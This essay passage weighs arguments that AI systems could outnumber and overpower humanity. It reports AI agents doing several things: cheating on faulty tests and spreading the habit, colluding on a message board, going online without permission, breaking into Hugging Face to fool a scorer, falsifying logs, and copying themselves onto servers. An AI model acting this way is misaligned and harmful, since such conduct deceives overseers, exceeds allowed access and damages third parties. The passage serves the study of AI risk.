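The most recent estimate, by Li and Bye, covers the whole world. They used projected shipments of the scarce memory from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Running nonstop, the agents on the best models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This projection assumes that all the chips run agents, and delays in building data centres could mean that the world reaches this capacity later.

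Some forecasts assume fewer copies that think much faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 per cent of its computing power.

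| Estimate | Hardware | Copies | Speed assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | What one developer used for training, around 2036 | 300 million for a year | Human |
| Karnofsky's method with McCandlish's figure | What Anthropic used to train a typical 2026 model | At most 32,000 for a year | Human |
| Epoch AI | What OpenAI used to run models in 2025 | Work of about 7 million people | Included in the count |
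| AI 2027 | 6 per cent of a leading company's computing, end of 2027 | About 1 million | 50 times human |
| Amodei | What one developer uses for training, around 2027 | Millions | 10 to 100 times human |
| Li and Bye | Chips produced worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | Tens to hundreds of millions; 1.9 billion on a cheaper model | Hours counted, not speed |

So the world could have about as many AIs as Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million nearly a decade early, but one developer would not have that many. This changes the argument considerably, because his first 300 million copies all come from the same weights and belong to the company that trained them. Li and Bye's agents would run on different models for many owners, and the cheaper models would be less capable.

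The first AI to match top experts may also be too expensive to run in such numbers. Developers often get the best results from a model by letting it use far more tokens on each problem. If the first human-level AI needs a lot of computing power for each hour of expert work, developers might be able to run only a small number of copies at first.

### From numbers to power

Karnofsky writes that a population of AIs about as large as humanity and seeking to disempower it is "most of what we need to know". But small groups have governed much larger populations for most of recorded history, generally because they were organised and armed and the larger populations were not.

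Organising hundreds of millions of workers would be a new problem, since the world's largest employer has only about 2.1 million. If a company suddenly gained 300 million AI copies, somebody would need to decide what each should do, in what order, and who should check the results. The copies would have some advantages over new employees, since nobody would have to recruit or train them one at a time and they could supervise each other. Companies would also have had years of practice with smaller numbers of agents. I expect the extra copies would be easiest to use on jobs that divide into independent pieces, such as searching software for errors.

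There also has to be enough demand for the AIs' work. Li and Bye calculate that if just a fifth of the new hardware did paid work at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand may catch up, or there may be more agents than profitable work. Idle agents would be a threat only if they had goals of their own, and in that case the surplus would make them cheap to run.

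It may be better to compare the number of copies with the workforce of a single field than with all of humanity. Epoch AI pointed out that 7 million digital workers would be a tiny number next to the world's workforce but would far exceed the staff of the leading AI companies, which it put at around 10,000. Even the 32,000 copies from the 2026 calculation would outnumber that staff by about three to one. A population far too small to run an economy could therefore do most of the work in one important field, and the rogue agents Cotra describes need only one company.

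#### Research that has to wait

Adding workers does not necessarily speed up research. One critic of Karnofsky's essay observed that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no clear acceleration in scientific progress. The critic thought that science depends heavily on instruments, data, earlier ideas and institutions, and that extra intelligence does little to shorten the wait for them. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, much of it spent on building and testing.

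This is a strong objection to stories in which AIs quickly invent new weapons. It matters less for the low-tech route, where the AIs don't need new science. It also applies less to research on AI itself, whose experiments are mostly computer programs.

AI research has its own bottleneck, however, because AI copies and experiments need the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company short of computing power for experiments should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher. On this view, a million such copies would mostly take computing power away from experiments.

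Recent evidence favours Karnofsky on this point. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report, and one company's progress on AI is weak evidence about fighter aircraft. But Cotra's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI labour can't speed up AI research until AI has better ideas than the best humans.

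#### Speed

Speed helps with work that has to happen in order, where adding more copies does little. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could work through a year of planning in about a week. It would also spend a lot of time waiting, and a day's wait for a supplier to answer an email would be like a seven-week wait for a person. Amodei allows for this in his definition of powerful AI, which says that the physical world and other software may limit how fast the copies can act. An AI that relied on hired people, courts or elections would have to work at their pace for those parts of its plan, though it could run many such plans at once.

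#### Shared mistakes

A thousand copies of one model may all miss the same problem in a plan because they have the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots, whereas a thousand people who check it independently will notice different problems. Different instructions and further training would make the copies less alike, and Amodei imagines groups of copies specialised for particular tasks.

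This weakness would matter a great deal in a takeover attempt, because a decoy that fooled one copy would probably fool many others. Defenders who had the same weights could also run the model thousands of times in invented situations to learn how it tends to behave, which they can't do with a human opponent. But the copies' similarity might also make it easier for them to cooperate.

### Whether the copies would act together

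Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity. Without that assumption, 300 million copies are just 300 million workers with different jobs.

Amodei agrees with much of Karnofsky's argument about ability, and writes that a country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But he doubts that models are likely to pursue only one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found them psychologically more complicated, with a range of humanlike motives and personas picked up from human writing. Amodei still worries that some of the strange behaviour that emerges from training will be coherent, persistent and destructive. This claim is more modest than Karnofsky's premise, and it leaves open whether most copies would have the same destructive aim at the same time.

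The best experimental evidence on how behaviour spreads between agents concerns cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Most were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

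Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated.

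Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

These results show how quickly a bad habit can spread through a group of similar agents without anyone planning it. They are much weaker evidence that agents would form a lasting conspiracy. Each cheating agent was solving its own immediate problem, and copying a neighbour's answer made that easier. The agent didn't have to trust the neighbour, keep a secret or give anything up for a later reward. A takeover would require all three, probably for months.

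The habit was also short-lived. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, against 32 per cent for the comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent, and the difference between the groups largely disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A shared aim that vanished with each new conversation would be useless for a takeover, although agents with a lasting shared memory might keep such an aim. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that get into such a memory, or into training data, would cause lasting misalignment.

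Honest agents could also interfere. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's work. When one honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. This suggests that a few dissenters could stop some kinds of bad behaviour if they spoke up early.

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the results don't show that one company's models are always safer. They do suggest that behaviour that spreads easily among copies of one model may stop spreading when it reaches a different model.

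The experiments all used one kind of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents coordinated on something more elaborate in July 2026. But to go from a joint attack during one task to a joint plan for the future of the world, agents would have to keep pursuing the same goal after the task ended.

### The balance of power

One objection to the claim that numbers would let AIs defeat humanity is that only some of the AIs might rebel. If 20 million of 200 million capable agents rebel, they face the other 180 million as well as the whole human population. Doubling the number of agents would double both groups of AIs and give the rebels no advantage over the others. The rebels' chances depend on the share of agents that join them, which Karnofsky's calculation does not estimate.

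The owners of the other agents would have good reasons to use them against the rebels. Companies want their AIs to work only for them, so they would probably already be watching their agents closely with the help of other AIs. Many of the computers would also be hard for the rebels to reach. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that much of the world's AI computing power belongs to or serves users other than frontier labs, including smaller developers and people running models whose weights are public.

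Not every misaligned AI would be a natural ally of the rebels, either. AIs with different aims could have as much to fear from each other as from humans, who could offer some of them a better deal. An AI recruiting others would also have to find out which ones it could trust. If it sent them emails, an investigator could pose as a conspirator and send emails too. If AIs proved their intentions by letting each other inspect their inner workings, people could use the same methods to look for disloyalty.

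Karnofsky's reply, that the AIs on every side might work together, only restates the assumption in dispute. A better reply is that there are far fewer models than owners. Thousands of businesses can rent copies of the same model, and if that model has a dangerous aim, every copy has it. A balance of power between the businesses would then offer little protection, since the same AI would be working for all of them.

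Copies of one model might also trust each other more easily than strangers could, because each can make a good guess at what another would do by considering what it would do itself. An investigator can exploit this by staging a conspiracy and seeing whether a copy joins in, but this fails if copies can tell a staged conspiracy from a real one.

Computing power could become more concentrated as well. OpenAI and Anthropic increased theirs faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the share outside the top companies could change significantly in the next few years. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 per cent in China. Cheap training works against concentration because it lets more groups build capable models of their own. That would make more varied AIs available for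 defence, but backslashN worries that it would also undermine international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips.

One of Vaid's experiments gives the balance-of-power argument some support even when all the AIs are the same. The reviewer that judged the cheats was a copy of the same model as the agents it reviewed, but it approved only 1 cheat out of 172 because it had a different job. It also had nothing to gain by approving them. A reviewer that expected to share in the results of a successful takeover would be a much harder test, and defenders would need their AIs to pass it when betrayal looked most likely to work.

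## Breaking into computers

An AI that owns nothing has to get what it needs from people, and much of what people own is on computers or can be reached through them. In the published stories, AIs break into computers to get servers, money, information and leverage.

Servers matter most at the start, because a developer can switch off an AI that runs only on the developer's machines. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In his example, an AI finds a way to run on a cloud company's hardware, either by paying for the service or without the knowledge of the people who are paying. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. The AI could then hack more hardware or find a way to get money, such as Bitcoin.

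An AI can use stolen money to pay for more servers and human help, as Shulman's AIs do when they act early. It can learn from stolen information whether anyone suspects it. It can also gain leverage by holding something that people need or want to keep secret, such as a hospital's records or a minister's messages. This leverage matters most at the end of a takeover without any new technology, when the AI has to use blackmail in place of military force. But hacking is of little use against weapons that aren't connected to any network.

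Karnofsky's lone AI starts with no money and no allies, so his story depends on its first break-in. He could leave that step almost unexplained because computer security is poor. Human criminals and spies regularly break into the systems of rich companies, so an AI with only their level of skill could do the same. In 2022 this argument relied on what people could do. Since July 2026 there has also been a case in which AI agents broke in without anyone asking them to.

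### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent software with a specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the scores would reflect everything the models could do. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

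Three outside researchers later studied the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

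OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It begins two months before the attack and includes several occasions when staff noticed something wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file it can't find, and others soon start leaving notes too |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team notices |
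| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed online and shares them with the others |
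| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces the attack to its own agents, and tells Hugging Face and then the public |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Three days later, it told Hugging Face that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

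#### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw cannot be exploited in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from the hardest 22 per cent.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, largely because they wanted to fool an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, which they had worked out within hours of finding each other. But the agents expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for not using the specified flaw. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't actually check whether they had used that flaw. Early reports, including Platformer's, had explained the attack as an attempt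 to steal the answers.

#### How they worked together

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in less than a week. One agent became something like a manager. While it was active, it handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and vetoing each other's plans, though these rules sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict.

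Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, to get results that would help the other agents. This goes further than Vaid's experiments on cheating, in which an agent that copied a cheat gave nothing up. But the recruiters looked for agents that had little to lose because they were near the end of their run or thought the scorer would fail them anyway. A months-long conspiracy would require much larger sacrifices.

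Once the break-in began to succeed on 11 July, the other projects largely stopped. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task. Agents sometimes held back from particular actions on ethical grounds, but seldom from the attack itself. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes an agent that chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its stolen access. Another agent gave up its plan to email a real person after a third vetoed it as "social engineering".

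#### What they got

OpenAI found that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one. They gained administrator access to a connected group of machines, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other company's service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or the software it distributes.

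None of this helped the agents much. By the morning of 12 July, many of them had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators that the investigators could identify. The others had found little about the scorer and were losing interest. The attack had therefore largely faded a week before OpenAI noticed it. The agents attacked Hugging Face only to find clues about a test, so they are a poor match for Sable or Karnofsky's lone AI, which break into servers to keep using them.

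The incident also casts doubt on hacking benchmarks as a measure of what models can do. Agents that find a way to produce every answer without doing the tasks could get a high score that is only weak evidence of the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. The scores also left out what these agents did instead, which was harder than most of the tasks.

#### Limits of the outside inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. OpenAI also set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the notes agents wrote in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

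The inquiry also didn't cover the two questions that matter most for a takeover, which are how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To answer the second, investigators would probably need to run the research model in new situations, but they had no access to it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers didn't either.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which they estimate covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Even if Sol was honest, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the investigators worry that their account makes the agents' motives look too innocent or their teamwork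 too impressive.

Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received. But the investigators say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw, which makes it hard to blame the attack on a badly worded prompt.

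### How alarming the attack was

Cotra called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent that changed a test so that it would pass, or opened a file of answers. Compared with that, she wrote, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how close it came to takeover on several scales, including how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious their aims are and how much they deceive, rather than estimating the probability of takeover. She thought another jump of the same size could be enough to make agents try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

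Cotra's figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the remaining half is. If we count only what the agents are willing to do, attacking a company to do well on a test may be halfway to attacking it for power. But takeover also requires control over people with weapons, and the agents had made no progress towards that. The figure makes more sense as a description of how quickly the agents' behaviour had changed than of how much of a takeover they had completed.

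Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay that the hack was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. OpenAI's timeline supports his view. Staff saw the agents using a message board in June and let the test continue, and they restarted testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't recognised the significance of the message board at that time, and concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

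But negligence doesn't rule out danger from the AIs. Nearly all the takeover stories include people who overlook a warning, and in AI 2027 a committee reads the warning and votes to carry on. Incidents at other companies also suggest that OpenAI wasn't unusually careless, so the explanation isn't reassuring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by major AI companies did things their users didn't want, got out of a test environment or falsified their results. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had done some unauthorised hacking (Veiga 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that he expects more such incidents.

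Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said that the test environment's security was extremely lax and that the agents communicated because they were rewarded for communicating. A passage from OpenAI's report, quoted by one of Cal Newport's readers, is good evidence for part of this. It says that the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training happened while the first message board existed, so the model had probably learned that looking for other agents led to rewards.

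Misra offers this explanation to correct talk of rogue AI, but it also describes how an AI can become misaligned. OpenAI wanted agents that would keep trying and work well in teams, but the agents it got kept trying after they should have given up and formed a team to attack another company. Cotra worries that the same kind of training could produce something worse, and Misra's explanation gives no reason to think it couldn't. His point about security is more encouraging, since developers already know many ways to isolate a test better.

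In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport tries to make agents less mysterious by describing what they are. A fairly simple program asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer, and then asks again. The article originally described the swarm as a way for one such program to split a long job into pieces. Newport corrected this on 1 September, after readers pointed out that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of separate programs that were never meant to interact. The correction considerably weakens his argument, because it means OpenAI hadn't built the teamwork into the test. Newport was most surprised that unrelated programs had started leaving messages for each other.

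Newport has a stronger case about the agents' written reasoning. Studies have found that a model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its answer, and models are trained on a lot of science fiction in which AIs plot against people. When one of the agents wrote "Sacrifice rational", the line may therefore have reflected the stories in its training data more than its reason for acting.

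This is a good reason to be careful with the most quotable lines, but much of the evidence doesn't depend on them. The agents already had the answers but spent days studying the scorer, which is hard to explain unless they expected it to catch them. One of Newport's readers argued that describing agents as having beliefs and goals is useful because it gives us testable predictions. Someone who used that description on 9 July would have predicted the next few days fairly well, whether or not anything in the agents resembles a human belief.

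Newport thinks companies should stop running such systems without supervision and should be liable for the damage if they don't. Cotra could agree with most of that, but they disagree about whether companies will stop. Newport thinks agents that run for long periods on their own will not be the future of AI. Another reader replied that these agents can do things that systems with a human in the loop cannot, and that having a person approve every step doesn't scale.

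OpenAI adds that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. This matters for customers but is less reassuring about takeover, because the agents in Cotra's scenario also work inside an AI company, where they may run without those safeguards.

### When people direct the hacking

In most known cases of AI breaking into computers, the AI was working for a human. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Anthropic said the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Veiga).

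By September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic had described several new cases of criminals and government hackers using swarms of AI agents to automate their attacks, according to Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Some of these attackers had started with Claude and switched to models with public weights when Claude's safeguards hindered them. Researchers at the company Calif also used AI to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to show that it could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat without victims clicking on anything.

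In these cases, people chose the targets and wanted the results, so the cases are evidence of the models' abilities but not of their motives. The cases also show that a company can't control these abilities for long by refusing bad requests if attackers can switch to a model that nobody supervises.

Widespread criminal use of AI might also help a misaligned AI indirectly, because investigators who expect human gangs to attack with swarms of agents will look for a gang when they find a swarm. Hugging Face worked out within days that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it couldn't tell which model it was or who was behind it. In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a model with public weights. Only OpenAI's records showed that nobody had ordered the attack. This makes Kraus's complaint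 that the intelligence agencies in Sable's story blame humans too readily look a little weaker, although Hugging Face never doubted that an AI had done the work.

On the other hand, these crimes give defenders practice. A lone AI might surprise everyone if there had been no AI crime before it, but one that appeared in 2027 would face companies that had spent years dealing with hostile agents.

### Attack and defence

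Hugging Face caught the intruders with its own AI. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts. After the attack, the company had other agents review more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, because records of an attack contain a lot of material that looks like an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. The defenders went to an open model for much the same reason as the criminals who gave up on Claude. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before they need one, but doesn't conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

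Finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. If defenders search their own software with AI before attackers do, each discovery can make everyone safer. When OpenAI discovered in early July that its agents had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, it reported the flaw to that company on 6 July, which allowed the developer to fix it for every customer. OpenAI also blocked the route the agents were using and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw in the same software.

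Attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to fix every flaw they know about on every system. A company like Google can do this fairly quickly. Ortutay reports that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software and build up their defences. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but a school still needs staff to install the updates. Faster discovery could even make these institutions less secure for a while, because attackers can learn from a published patch that a flaw exists.

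How much this matters for takeover depends on what the AI wants. A school's computers are nearly useless for running copies of an advanced model. Aguirre told Ortutay that an AI might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, though criminals seeking a ransom would, and a hostile government might. The computers most useful to an AI are in large data centres, whose owners can afford good security and have a strong incentive to notice if somebody else is using their chips. Computing power should therefore be harder to steal than the means to threaten people. Hacking a hospital or water system would be a good way to threaten people but would provide little useful computing power.

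But companies that can afford good security don't always have it. OpenAI is a leading AI company and was running a hacking test, so it had more reason than most to expect trouble, yet it took from 8 July to 19 July to notice that something was seriously wrong. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, noticed first. Both companies have since improved their monitoring. More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, have warned in an open letter that the world has a "limited window" to prepare for far more widespread and sophisticated attacks, Axios reports. Nobody has yet shown whether attackers or defenders will gain more from better AI over the next few years. Well-run companies may become safer while everyone else becomes easier to attack.

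### Amodei's botnet warning

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, argues that the AI industry should slow down. It warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", which is a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Amodei thought the botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, explains that Amodei had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also committed Anthropic to the first step of a three-part plan for slowing down, whether or not its competitors did the same. The period he gave runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

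Several security experts immediately objected to Amodei's forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it is made up of many different networks and technologies. She thought it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice, and Amodei had given few details. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they could become reality. Aaronson had earlier made a similar complaint about gaps in the story. It applies more to Amodei's forecast than to Cotra's, because Cotra at least lists the steps.

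The most specific objection is about computing power. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its operator very little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the hardware to run it. If the model is commercial, its owner can watch the swarm and cut it off. If the model has public weights, someone has to pay for the computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host the best current models, which need massive data centres.

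Lee's leash is real, but it works only if somebody is monitoring the AI. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI owned the model, the hardware and the records, yet its agents worked on the attack for days without its knowledge. OpenAI also paid for all the computing. Thickstun's objection applies more to an AI that has escaped than to one that stays where it is, as Cotra's rogue agents do. Models that need fewer chips would also weaken both objections.

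Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that a swarm of agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Ortutay recalls a 2024 accident that makes this claim believable, in which a security firm's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world.

The accident also shows that disabling computers can do widespread damage without giving anyone control. People repaired the computers, the flights resumed, and the firm responsible gained no power over anyone. A botnet of the kind Amodei describes would be harder to remove because it would resist, and its operator could threaten more damage. To take over this way, the AI would have to keep up the threat for as long as people were trying to end it, so it would need copies of itself running on hardware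 that they couldn't find or didn't dare to switch off. Thickstun said he would find such fears more realistic if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems.

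## Paying for and running copies that nobody can switch off

Some of the evidence Thickstun asked for already existed. In May 2026, four months before he spoke to Ortutay, researchers published tests in which AI agents broke into servers and set up working copies of a model there. But the servers were easy targets, and the copied models were much smaller than the ones Thickstun had in mind. It is now fairly clear that a model can copy itself, but less clear that one capable enough to be dangerous could find somewhere to run.

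A copy outside its developer's control needs the weights, hardware with enough memory to run them, and a way to pay for that hardware or use it without paying. In the takeover stories, the AI acquires money and servers together because a rented server stops when the account is empty, and an AI that isn't running can't earn anything. Stolen servers cost the AI nothing, but their owners can take them back.

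Autonomous replication is when an AI system gets resources and sets up working copies of itself without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the copies can themselves replicate across the internet. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) give a stricter definition in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An AI meets it if it can make money, use the money to get computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change its approach when something fails. The definition doesn't require the AI to steal its own weights, because a person might leak or steal them first.

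Kinniment and colleagues argued that once an AI can do all this, it becomes very hard to set an upper bound on what else it can do, because evaluators would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years. At that scale, they wrote, even "low-tech" threats such as blackmail or paying people to commit crimes could cause significant harm.

### What the replication tests found

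The 2023 study is now mostly of historical interest. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest ones. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to write a fraudulent email to a particular student, who had agreed to take part, but it researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

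*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks in four areas: getting resources, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. The researchers tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication yet, but the models succeeded on many of the tasks and were improving quickly. The models could rent cloud servers and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to set up copies that kept running reliably and to pass the identity checks that banks and other companies make on new customers.

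The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 families. Replicating is harder than succeeding at these tasks separately, because an AI has to get every stage right in the same attempt. An agent with an even chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 6 per cent of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported more alarming results on a shorter task. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they connected two of their own computers and tested whether an agent on one could set up a working copy of itself on the other. The two models they used, both with public weights, succeeded in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues,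 2025) reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems tested could copy themselves, in some cases without explicit instructions to do so.

The Fudan agents already had access to the computer they were copying themselves to. They mostly had to move some files and start a program, which system administrators do every day. The results show that this last step is no longer much of an obstacle, even for fairly weak models. An agent in the real world would first need access to somebody's computer.

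In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested whether AI agents could break into a server and then set up a working copy of a model on it. The researchers had deliberately made the servers vulnerable. The Qwen models, which have public weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

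| Model | Model it copied | Runs in which it refused | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 33% | 15% |
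| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 62% | 19% | 7% |
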